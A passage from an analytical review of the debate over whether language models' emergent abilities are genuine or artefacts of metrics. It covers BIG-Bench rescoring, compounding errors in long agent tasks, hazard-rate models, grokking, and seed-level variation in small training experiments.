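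Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed possible jumps. Berti and colleagues report that the cut-off was a score of 100, which they consider too strict, and suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might also count. On a percentage scale, a score above 100 requires a median step of less than one point, so the original cut-off mostly selects curves with a long, nearly flat stretch at the bottom. Berti and colleagues' own example of a jump, in the second row of the table, would fail the looser cut-off too.

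Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also used the jumps that Wei had listed by hand. These appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and two of those, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92 per cent of the jumps.

To interpret the 92 per cent figure, we need to know what share of all combinations of task, metric and model family use these two metrics, which the paper doesn't report. If 100 of 1,000 combinations showed a jump, 92 of those jumps would be under the two metrics. If 920 of the 1,000 combinations used these metrics, the rate of jumps would be 10 per cent with or without them, so the metrics would make no difference. If only 300 used them, the rate would be about 31 per cent with them and 1 per cent without, which would be strong evidence for the Stanford explanation.

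The count of 39 metrics has a similar problem. Judging by their names, eight of them measure social bias, where nobody would look for an emerging ability. Others, such as "custom_score" and "targets_reached", may belong to a single task. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics, so jumps could have appeared under the others. A comparison restricted to those tasks would be more convincing than the overall percentage.

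They also warn that searching so many combinations will turn up some jumps by chance. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, and put the total at around a million combinations, although these figures multiply to 88,000. If noise alone made one combination in a thousand look like a jump, there would be 88 false jumps. The hand-made list had some protection against this, because Wei and colleagues set aside 40 tasks that fitted none of their categories, including some with too few questions to show a clear trend.

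### LaMDA under the Brier score

BIG-Bench made the outputs of one private model family, Google's LaMDA, available. Schaeffer and colleagues picked tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored the outputs with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count three tasks on which this happened. A fourth, on Swahili proverbs, showed no jump under either metric.

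This is better evidence than the BIG-Bench count, because it compares two metrics on the same outputs. It shows that the probabilities were changing while the grade stayed flat, but not that the models were getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a Brier score also improves when a model merely becomes less overconfident.

There is evidence that this happened in LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks with apparent jumps, Wei and colleagues tracked the average loss (negative log-probability) on the correct and incorrect options, and both fell as the models grew. Both can fall, even though the probabilities of all the options add up to 1, because the losses are averages. A model that puts 99 per cent on one of two options at random has an average loss of 2.31 on the correct option and the same on the incorrect one. If it puts 50 per cent on each, both losses fall to 0.69,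 although it is still no better than chance at identifying the correct option.

Wei and colleagues explain their result in this way, noting that larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two averages separated only at a certain scale, where accuracy rose substantially. The gap between them is continuous, and it stayed small while the loss was improving. The smooth curve and the jump may therefore both be accurate for these tasks, with the curve reflecting less extreme probabilities and the jump reflecting the ability to pick the right answer. One of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve is noisy.

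### Jumps made to order in vision networks

For the fourth study, Schaeffer and colleagues chose image processing because they knew of no reported jumps there. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard collection of small photographs. The average squared error of the reconstructions fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then defined a new metric, the share of test images with an error below a fixed cut-off. With certain cut-offs, this share stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

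The researchers also produced an apparent jump by requiring several correct answers at once. When transformers, the type of network behind language models, classified handwritten characters, their accuracy rose steadily with model size. When a network scored only if it classified every character in a sequence correctly, the curve resembled a published jump. Scoring a family of older image networks this way on handwritten digits gave a similar curve, especially when few model sizes were plotted.

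These experiments show that a metric can create a jump where the underlying error falls smoothly, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models. Showing that requires rescoring the language models' own outputs, which the Stanford paper does for two arithmetic tasks and a handful of multiple-choice tasks.

### How much the authors claimed

In the limitations section of the paper's conference version, Schaeffer and colleagues write that "nothing in this paper should be interpreted as claiming" that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They say only that some previously reported jumps appear to be mirages. They add that some abilities might really appear abruptly while others owe their jumps to the metric.

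In their May 2023 preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but they weakened this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" in the final version. Many people will have met the argument through *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric", and that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". None of the four studies supports the second claim, because none of them uses smaller models to forecast how a larger one will perform.

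### Jumps under finer metrics

Wei gives a counter-example to the claim that exact match and multiple-choice grade explain every jump. It comes from LaMDA's results on a BIG-Bench task that involves turning text in the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling. The cross-entropy loss on this task has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend, and Wei considers it hard to predict. The 2022 paper had already reported an "elbow" in the loss on three text-producing tasks, at the scale where the official score started to rise. Cross-entropy loss registers gradual improvement and has no all-or-nothing rule that could produce such a bend.

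But the amount of training data also increased at about the same place. Wei and colleagues report that the LaMDA models from 1.1 to 29 billion parameters were each trained on 132 to 142 billion tokens of text, the next size up on 292 billion, and the largest on 674 billion. The abilities appeared in the two largest models, so the extra data may have contributed to the kink. The kink would then be a result of how Google trained the models and not of the metric, but the case for a threshold in size alone would be weaker.

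Wei's second counter-example uses metrics that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues plotted every metric that BIG-Bench offers for three text-producing tasks. These included BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text, and BLEURT, a neural network trained to rate how close two texts are. All the curves rose sharply at the same scale. Berti and colleagues list phonetic transliteration, modified arithmetic, questions on the periodic table and translation from French among the tasks that jump under partial credit.

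Schaeffer and colleagues reply in an appendix that BLEU and ROUGE are themselves sharp metrics. BLEU multiplies the shares of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, then takes the fourth root, so the score is zero if any share is zero. A three-word answer scores 0 even if it matches its reference perfectly, because it contains no run of four words. In their simulations, a version of ROUGE fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5 to 10 per cent.

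How much this explains depends on the length of the texts. If each word in a long text is right with probability p, independently of the others, the four shares are about p, p², p³ and p⁴, and BLEU is about p^2.5. This bends the curve only about as much as requiring every word to be right in an answer of two or three words. On short answers, the zeros can have a large effect. The appendix doesn't discuss BLEURT, so the reply doesn't explain its sharp rise.

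### Scores that fall before they rise

Wei points to plots from the GPT-4 report and a paper on U-shaped scaling, in which performance declines over several model sizes and then suddenly rises. He doubts that any change of metric would make these curves look smooth or predictable.

A test called hindsight neglect shows how performance can decline as training compute grows. The model reads about a bet and has to say whether the odds made it worth taking. In all the solved examples in the prompt, good bets win money and bad bets lose it. The real question then describes a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models start near chance on this test and fall below it at around 10²² training FLOPs. The examples are correctly labelled, but they also fit the wrong rule of judging a bet by its outcome.

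Re-expressing a metric cannot remove a fall followed by a rise. Replacing the metric could in principle, and Wei gives no rescored results to rule this out. U-shaped curves are a more serious problem for predictability than for smoothness. The later rise could be gradual, but anyone extending the trend from smaller models would have forecast a change in the wrong direction.

A flat average can also conceal U-shaped curves. Berti and colleagues describe work in which performance on easy and hard questions follows opposite curves, so that overall performance appears flat. Suppose the easy half of a test scores 50, 60, 70 and 75 per cent on successive models, while the hard half scores 50, 40, 30 and 60. The overall scores are 50, 50, 50 and 67.5. This looks like a floor followed by a jump, though both halves were changing throughout. Scoring each half separately would reveal those changes without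 altering how individual answers are marked.

### The dispute in later surveys

In a survey first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, Berti and colleagues disagree with the Stanford paper. They accept that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but conclude, partly from newer training experiments, that others persist. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), an experimental paper, starts from the Stanford critique and reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures.

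The survey also includes evidence for gradual change. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed the scores of 1,186 language models on six benchmarks and of 4,569 models on six harder ones. They found no sharp transition on any of the twelve, though some curves were wavy or U-shaped. This is evidence against jumps as a general pattern across the field. It is weaker evidence against jumps within a single model family, because if each family jumps at a different size, their combined curve will rise gradually.

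Berti and colleagues cite Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), who argue that researchers cannot tell from a curve of scores, smooth or abrupt, whether an ability is emergent. They say researchers need to find a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour. The philosophical paper *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* also argues for a definition that takes account of what happens inside the model.

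More general works tend to present the dispute as open. *Emergence* (2025), a review that ranges from physics to sociology, quotes the Stanford abstract at length alongside Wei's 137 examples. The 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the suddenness contested but gives only the Stanford side. It states that underlying measures such as cross-entropy loss follow a smooth, predictable power law. The accompanying Stanford figure plots token edit distance, not cross-entropy loss, for four sizes of GPT-3, and Schaeffer and colleagues had used the power law only as an illustration.

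## When the task itself sets the threshold

Rescoring GPT-3's sums by token edit distance revealed steady improvement that exact match had hidden. Someone who believes the jumps are real can accept this result and still reply that a sum with only three of its four digits correct is useless. If an answer is useful only when all of it is right, a sharp rise in exact-match accuracy is a sharp rise in usefulness, even if another metric shows the same progress as steady.

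### Why people may care about the bent curve

Wei defends exact match for sums such as 15 + 23 because it is what people ultimately want to improve, and he points out that benchmarks influence what researchers work on. A benchmark that gave nearly full marks for the answer 37 would reward developers for building models that come close, but a close answer is little use to someone who needs the correct total.

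The hurdle analogy from Windows on Theory helps to explain the sharpness. Suppose the heights of an athlete's jumps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. With an average of 90 centimetres, the athlete clears a one-metre hurdle on 2 per cent of attempts. The success rate rises to 50 per cent with an average of 100 centimetres and to 98 per cent with an average of 110. Almost the whole rise happens over 20 centimetres of steady improvement. With a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, it would happen over 8, so the success rate rises more sharply for a more consistent athlete.

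In the LessWrong discussion of Schaeffer and colleagues, the sceptic about perplexity quoted an older complaint about GPT-3, that nothing about an error of 0.80 bits per character on a standard text collection explains why a model at that level is useful while one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. Another commenter answered that people could design a good benchmark for an ability such as hacking and forecast scores on it. The sceptic replied that, on the benchmarks of this kind they had seen, scores either did not improve smoothly or stopped matching performance on the real task at an unexpected time, but admitted that nobody seemed to have tried very hard.

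### Tasks in which every step counts

Many tasks are all or nothing because they consist of steps that must all succeed. Windows on Theory gives the example of a long chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, in which one mistake can send everything after it off track. The chance of completing the task is then the product of the chances of getting each step right, just as the chance of an exact match is the product of the chances of getting each token right.

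The post also notes that many real tasks, unlike sums, have components that people can't name until they have solved the task. Until then, they have no finer score to watch, such as the number of correct digits in a sum.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same multiplication in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to calculate how long a task a model can finish. If the steps are independent, each succeeds with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, then the success rate falls to s after H = ln s / ln p steps.

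| Chance of getting each step right | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising step accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent makes the feasible task ten times longer, and so does the much smaller gain from 99 to 99.9. For a fixed s, H is a strictly increasing function of p, so in this model it expresses step accuracy on a different scale. Progress can therefore be slowing in step accuracy but exponential in task length. Sinha and colleagues prefer task length because employers often pay people for their time, so the value of an automated worker may depend on how long a task it can finish. That reason doesn't depend on the shape of any curve, so they have grounds for the choice beyond straightening a curve, but those grounds are only as strong as the link between length and value.

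### Do steps fail independently?

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of independent steps with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. At each turn it must look up one word and add its number to a running total. The five largest of the seven models in the main test got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

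Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors they put in, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, so earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. Using larger models did not fix this. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have the problem.

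In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial models on tasks with long answers, without calculators or code. The models shifted letters along an alphabet, added long numbers and multiplied strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. On all 19 curves, accuracy fell faster with length than it would if errors were independent. The researchers model accuracy as exp(−βNα^(N−1)), where N is the length, β is a basic error rate and α measures how errors accumulate. If β is 0.001 and α is 1.05, accuracy is 98 per cent at 10 steps, 58 per cent at 50 and near zero at 100. With independent errors (α = 1), it would still be 90 per cent at 100 steps. Three other formulas with a similar sharp drop fitted about as well, so the data support the drop more firmly than they support this formula.

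Models also detect and repair errors, which makes long tasks easier than the simple formula implies. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors by AI agents, which are language models that operate software step by step to carry out tasks. The agents repaired 725 of these errors without help, often within a few steps. They repaired 55 per cent of errors on a set of desktop and browser tasks and 33 per cent on another set of web tasks. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It detected the mistake one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

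Other models correct far fewer of their mistakes. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B later corrected 19 per cent of its wrong steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning without outside feedback. It concludes that success on long tasks depends increasingly on the harness, the software around a model that carries out its actions and catches failures.

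If a model can repair its errors, one wrong step need not ruin a task, but repair doesn't necessarily change the shape of the curve. Suppose a model makes an error on 1 per cent of steps and has a 50 per cent chance of repairing each one. Unrepaired errors then occur on 0.5 per cent of steps. The task length at which success falls to 50 per cent doubles from 69 to 138 steps, but success still declines exponentially with length. The shape changes if some errors are harder to repair than others. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes early errors whose effects spread through later work until they are difficult to reverse, and presents a system that returns the agent to a saved earlier state.

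Some steps may also matter more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that errors concentrate on a few key tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the length of the text. If every token has a 1 per cent error rate, a 100-token answer is entirely right 37 per cent of the time. If only ten tokens have that error rate and the others almost never go wrong, the figure is about 90 per cent.

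### The half-life of an AI agent

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to software and research engineering tasks. He used data from METR, a research organisation that compares agents' success rates with the time people need for the same tasks. Ord's model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing for every minute of human work in a task. Its success rate then declines exponentially with task length, and its half-life is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If an agent completes half of one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks, because doubling the length squares the chance of success.

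Under the model, the task length an agent can manage with 80 per cent success is about a third of the length it can manage with 50 per cent. For 99 per cent success, it is about a seventieth. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50 per cent and 15 minutes at 80 per cent. That is a quarter rather than a third, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Human success declined more slowly. People completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard implies 6 per cent at 12 hours, but their success rate at that length was still above 20 per cent.

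Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes. The fit is weak evidence for poor recovery, because agents that repair a fixed share of their errors would also have a constant hazard.

In February 2026, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. New fits to METR's data had used the Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter k. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for agents and were about 0.37 for humans, so Ord concluded that the risk of failing declines as a task goes on.

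Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that these curves can't support that conclusion, for a reason Ord had mentioned in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 80 minutes. Average success is then 55 per cent on 20-minute tasks and 38 per cent on 40-minute tasks, whereas a single constant hazard that gave 55 per cent at 20 minutes would give only 30 per cent at 40. The hazard seems to fall, even though it is constant within each task, because most of the long tasks that agents complete come from the easier group.

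Zhao therefore looked at repeated runs of the same task. With a constant hazard, completing a 20-minute task twice is as hard as completing a 40-minute task of the same kind once. If the hazard fell during the task, succeeding twice would be harder, since both runs would have to get through the risky early part. Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five agents with the longest time horizons in METR's older data release, the results suggest a rising hazard. In the newer release, whether they do depends on how METR obtained the human times. All the results rest on assumptions that Zhao could not verify, for example that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if the hazard does rise, the reason could be either that mistakes compound or that longer tasks are disproportionately difficult for agents.

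The dispute matters for jumps because a higher k means that a task becomes feasible more suddenly. Suppose a better agent's curve keeps the same shape but stretches to longer tasks. For success on a given task to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time must grow 170-fold if k is 0.6, 22-fold if k is 1 and less than fivefold if k is 2. If Zhao is right that k is higher within single tasks than the average curve suggests, individual tasks can become feasible quite suddenly while the average over many tasks rises gradually.

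### The relevant regime

A curve's steepness matters only over the range of scores where somebody's decisions change, and only relative to the gap in scale between one model and the next. Let x₁ be the scale at which the score becomes high enough to affect a decision, and x₂ the scale at which further improvement stops mattering. If x₂/x₁ is smaller than the ratio of scale between successive models, the whole change can happen from one model to the next. If it is much larger, several models will show partial success along the way, however steep the plot looks.

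Wei defends the logarithmic horizontal axis by pointing to the size gaps between models. The three PaLM models have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so each is about eight times as large as the one before, while each LaMDA model is roughly twice as large as the one before. If a score goes from useless to reliable over a sixfold increase in size, the entire rise can fit between two neighbouring PaLM models, but it would take more than two LaMDA steps.

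The gap between 62 and 540 billion parameters takes up 90 per cent of the distance from the smallest PaLM model to the largest on a linear axis, but only about half on a logarithmic one, so a rise between those two models looks steeper on the logarithmic axis. On either axis, one model can't do the task and the next one can. A linear axis of training compute is still useful for showing what an improvement costs, because the computing bill grows with the number of operations.

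Wei accepts that the improvement might look smooth if developers trained models at many intermediate sizes. But he says that in practice they don't, and that even if they did, performance would still be flat below some threshold.

Which range of scores matters depends on the user. A programmer who checks every suggestion may find an agent useful when it succeeds half the time, while someone who leaves it unsupervised may need 99 per cent. Under Ord's half-life model, an agent that completes one-hour tasks 99 per cent of the time would complete tasks of about 70 hours half the time, so these two users would place the threshold at agents of very different ability.

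Sometimes the decisions change while scores are still near zero. A 1 per cent chance of success per attempt gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts, which matters if attempts are easy to make and someone can recognise a success. A later rise from 1 to 50 per cent would look dramatic on a plot of exact-match scores but might change little in practice.

### Whether the model itself has changed

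A threshold in the task can make a jump important even if nothing changes abruptly inside the model. If an official lowers a hurdle to 80 centimetres, an athlete's success rate rises earlier in training, though the athlete's strength develops as before. Similarly, if the sums in a test are longer, exact-match accuracy rises at a larger model size. A better harness can even take an agent over a threshold without any change to the model.

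Because the threshold makes the effects of progress non-linear, a jump in those effects doesn't show whether the progress itself was non-linear. A steady rise in partial credit doesn't show this either, because a network could change abruptly internally while its average score improved gradually.

Thresholds on single tasks also don't imply a jump in overall usefulness. If an athlete faces a hundred hurdles, each a centimetre higher than the last, the number they can clear grows about as steadily as the height they can reach. A large jump in usefulness requires many valuable tasks with thresholds close together.

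For some tasks, exact match is the metric that distorts the consequences. Hou and colleagues consider it right for sums, which have one acceptable answer, and insufficient for translations and summaries, which have many. Long assignments often have useful parts. Zhuang and colleagues built a benchmark of engineering assignments, MettleBench, that measures both full completion and progress through a checklist. Suppose an assignment has 20 requirements, and an agent meets each one independently with the same probability:

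| Average share of requirements met | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

An agent that meets 80 per cent of the requirements is already valuable if the client can use the finished parts or pay someone to do the rest, so scoring only full completion greatly understates what the agent can do. Full completion is the better metric when the requirements are parts of a security system, because one gap may make the rest worthless.

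One of the LessWrong commenters gave pathogen design as an example of an all-or-nothing task, where a model that can do 90 per cent of the work is tolerable but one that can do all of it is deadly. Even then, the threshold depends on whether anyone using the model could do the remaining 10 per cent.

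## Controlled training experiments

Researchers can inspect every weight in a small network throughout training, so they can look for changes that a test score doesn't show. They can also repeat the training hundreds of times. In the first experiments below, scale means the number of training steps, and model size is fixed.

### Hidden progress on parities

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on sparse parity. Each example is a random string of, say, 50 bits. The answer is "odd" if three hidden positions contain an odd number of 1s, and "even" otherwise. There are 19,600 ways to choose three positions out of 50. A learner that relies on only two of the three correct positions is right half the time, because the third bit reverses the answer in half of all strings.

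All 15 network designs tested could learn the task on strings of 10 to 30 bits with two to four hidden positions. In almost all of them, the error rate stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then fell quickly. The loss had the same plateau and drop, so all-or-nothing marking can't explain the shape. The shape also depends on the network's design, since the error began to fall at once in wide networks built from polynomials.

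Barak and colleagues found that networks make slow, steady progress during the plateau. If they were guessing at random until they hit on the right positions, some would succeed almost immediately, but in a million trials none did. At each step, training nudges every weight in the direction that would reduce the loss on the current examples. Most of each nudge is noise, but the weights on the hidden positions also get a slight push that always points the same way. The total push grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the total noise grows only with the square root of that number. If the push is a hundredth of the noise in a single step, the total push is a tenth of the total noise after 100 steps, equal to it after 10,000 and ten times larger after a million. The loss starts to fall only when the weights on the hidden positions have outgrown all the others.

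The researchers also analysed an idealised network whose input comes in blocks, each with exactly one hidden position. With three blocks, the weight v on each hidden position starts at 1 and grows at a rate of v², so v = 1/(1 − t), where t is the fraction of training time that has passed. The table applies their formulas to blocks with 10,000 irrelevant bits each.

| Training time elapsed | Weight on each hidden position | Error rate |
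|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.0% |
| 90% | 10 | 49.97% |
| 95% | 20 | 49.8% |
| 99% | 100 | 34% |
| 99.5% | 200 | 6.5% |

In this idealised case the error rate always falls as the weight rises, so the weight can in principle be calculated from the error rate. In practice nobody could do this, because halfway through training the weight has doubled but the error rate is only 0.0002 percentage points below one half. A test would need about 240 billion strings to detect that difference reliably.

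Windows on Theory presents this result as similar to the Stanford rescoring of GPT-3's sums, since both cases have a smoother measure. But token edit distance needs only the model's answers and an answer key, whereas this measure requires the weights and knowledge of which positions matter. Barak and colleagues also tracked the furthest that any weight had moved from its starting value, which doesn't require knowing the positions. They chose that quantity based on their theory of the mechanism.

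### Grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later gets unseen ones right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 60 + 70 gives 17. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), test accuracy rose to nearly 100 per cent.

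The researchers then worked out how the finished network adds:

1. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, in effect placing 60 and 70 at two points on a clock face. It does this at five different speeds, or frequencies. At frequency 14, for example, each step from one number to the next moves 14/113 of the way round.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles, using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum, to get the angle of a + b.
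3. For each possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the angle between a + b and c, which is largest when c is correct, and adds up the results for the five frequencies.

One frequency would not be enough to clearly separate the correct answer from every wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, close to the correct answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

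Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues defined two measures and applied them to earlier stages of training. For the restricted loss, they kept only the waves at the five key frequencies (and a constant) in the network's outputs and computed the loss. This loss falls as the addition mechanism improves. For the excluded loss, they removed only the key frequencies and computed the loss on the training pairs. This loss rises when the network shifts from memory to the mechanism.

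| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network memorised the training examples in the first period and built the addition mechanism in the second. In the third it discarded what it had memorised, because training included weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights. The test loss dropped only in this third period. As with parities, the change was abrupt in the loss as well as in the accuracy.

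The restricted loss is smoother than the test loss, but its curve still changes direction at about the time grokking begins. Computing it also requires the five frequencies that the researchers read off the finished network, and nobody watching the network at epoch 5,000 would have known which frequencies to keep. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes, researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues write that they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen, and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

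The delay also depends on the training set-up. The networks didn't grok without weight decay or a similar form of regularisation. With enough training data, the training and test losses still fell sharply, but they fell together, without the long delay.

### The same recipe with different seeds

Most plots of ability against model size use one training run per size. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting weights and the order of its training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports experiments in which only the seed varied between runs at each size.

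In the addition experiment, the researchers trained 200 small transformers at each size on sums with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. To make this feasible, they had the models write their answers backwards and added markers showing which digits belong together. In a counting experiment with 250 seeds per size, the models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to continue to 60. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, with some models handling the longer problems and others failing.

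Clusters like these can produce a jump in a plot even if the probability of success changes steadily with size. Suppose that at five successive sizes, 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of runs succeed, and that a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed one scores 0. The average score then rises evenly, from 9 per cent to 27, 45, 63 and 81. A researcher who trains one model per size has a 57 per cent chance of seeing a single jump from 0 to 90 with no falls, a 41 per cent chance of seeing the score fall at least once, and a 2 per cent chance of seeing a flat line.

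The addition results resembled this example. The most common score jumped at a certain model size, while the share of runs above 20 per cent accuracy changed gradually. However, highly successful runs appeared suddenly when the models went from two layers to three. The researchers interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Layers come in whole numbers, so they could not test a model in between.

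The counting experiment also produced a U-shaped curve, with average accuracy first falling and then rising as the models became wider. The average among successful runs (those above 50 per cent) rose throughout, so the dip came from a change in how often runs succeeded.

Two further experiments used language. In the first, the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last layers with random weights and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They trained the smaller model with 80 random seeds at each mixture. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most of the smaller models scored near zero, well below chance (25 per cent), because they failed to answer in the required format. With 10 per cent, they split into a cluster near zero and another at 25 per cent or above. With more than 20 per cent, all of them scored at about chance or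 better. The split therefore mainly reflects whether a model learned to give a valid answer, and to a lesser extent its knowledge of the subjects.

In the second language experiment, models turned statements into questions. The correct question for "The dog that can't swim will bark" is "Will the dog that can't swim bark?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" Both rules fitted the training questions, but they gave different answers on the test sentences. Of 80 models with six layers, most scored 100 per cent and some scored 0, so the two groups had learned different rules. Models with three layers formed a single cluster around 70 per cent and applied neither rule consistently.

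The researchers checked whether all-or-nothing marking had created the clusters by rescoring the tasks using loss. For addition and counting, they took the largest token loss in each test problem and averaged it over the problems. For the language tasks, they used the average loss on the correct answer. The clusters remained, most visibly where successes and failures were fairly evenly split. On MMLU with the 10 per cent mixture, Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far results depart from the best-fitting single-peaked distribution, gave p < 0.001. A population with one peak would produce so large a departure in fewer than one sample in a thousand. The paper also reports a significant result for question formation, but gives no p-value. It reports no test for addition or counting, so readers have to judge those clusters from the plots. The distribution of loss on the general training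 text had only one peak across 80 seeds, so runs can have similar losses on that text and still differ widely on a particular task.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends this work to the timing of learning within a run. It uses Pythia, a suite of language models with published checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Certain abilities appeared sharply, at random times during training, when a model learned the attention patterns a task needs, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on. Unlike the partly reset Qwen models, these models learned language from scratch. However, ten seeds are few for finding clusters. If a fifth of all runs fail, there is an 11 per cent chance that ten runs include no failure.

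### Peaks depend on the scale

Re-expressing a metric can change the number of peaks in a distribution, so finding two clusters under a continuous metric does not by itself answer the reparametrisation objection.

Let F(x) be the share of runs that score x or less. If the scores vary continuously, F is an increasing function of the score, and replacing each score with F of that score spreads the runs evenly between 0 and 1. The reason is that, for any u in that range, exactly a share u of the runs ends up at or below u. Take 200 imaginary runs, spread evenly within each of three bands:

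| Accuracy | Runs | Runs per point of accuracy | Width of the band under F, in points | Runs per point under F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10% | 90 | 9 | 45 | 2 |
| 10 to 80% | 20 | 0.3 | 10 | 2 |
| 80 to 90% | 90 | 9 | 45 | 2 |

The accuracy scores have two peaks, but the new scores are spread evenly. A second function could turn this even spread into a bell curve or a distribution with five peaks.

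An ordinary change of units can also create peaks. Suppose 120 runs each assign a probability to the correct answer, and the log-odds of these probabilities are spread evenly from −6 to 6. About 38 of the probabilities are then below 10 per cent, 38 are above 90 per cent, and the other 44 are spread thinly in between. A histogram of the probabilities would have a peak at each end, although a histogram of the log-odds would be flat.

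The dip test has the same limitation. A p-value below 0.001 makes it unlikely that chance produced the two clusters in the loss, but the clusters could still vanish on another scale. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* also reports clusters in the lowest probability that a model gives to any correct token. This is a weaker check than it seems because, on a single problem, the lowest probability is e raised to minus the largest loss, so each metric can be calculated from the other. The two differ only because the researchers average over many problems.

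Re-expressing the scores preserves exact ties and empty ranges here, as it does in a curve. If 20 models score exactly 0 and 60 score exactly 100, they remain two separate groups. A researcher could choose a function that flattens the clusters at one model size, but the same function will not generally flatten them at the other sizes.

In the grammar experiment, the same training recipe produced some models that got every test question right and others that got every one wrong. This difference does not depend on the measurement scale. The share of runs above a cut-off does not depend on it either, provided the cut-off is converted along with the scores, because the share is based on a count of runs. The finding that this share rises gradually with model size is therefore more secure than the claim that there are two kinds of model. The average score is less secure because averaging requires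 an interval scale.

### Simultaneous breaks in a small language model

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* makes a different argument for sudden change, that several continuous measures break at the same moment. The study trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five seeds and up to 600 epochs. At each checkpoint, the model generated 30,000 characters. Each generated word was counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the training text and incorrect otherwise.

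Between epochs 230 and 250, several statistics changed together. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then fell sharply. The training and validation losses stayed smooth. The horizontal axis was linear, so the steepness of the changes was not caused by a logarithmic axis.

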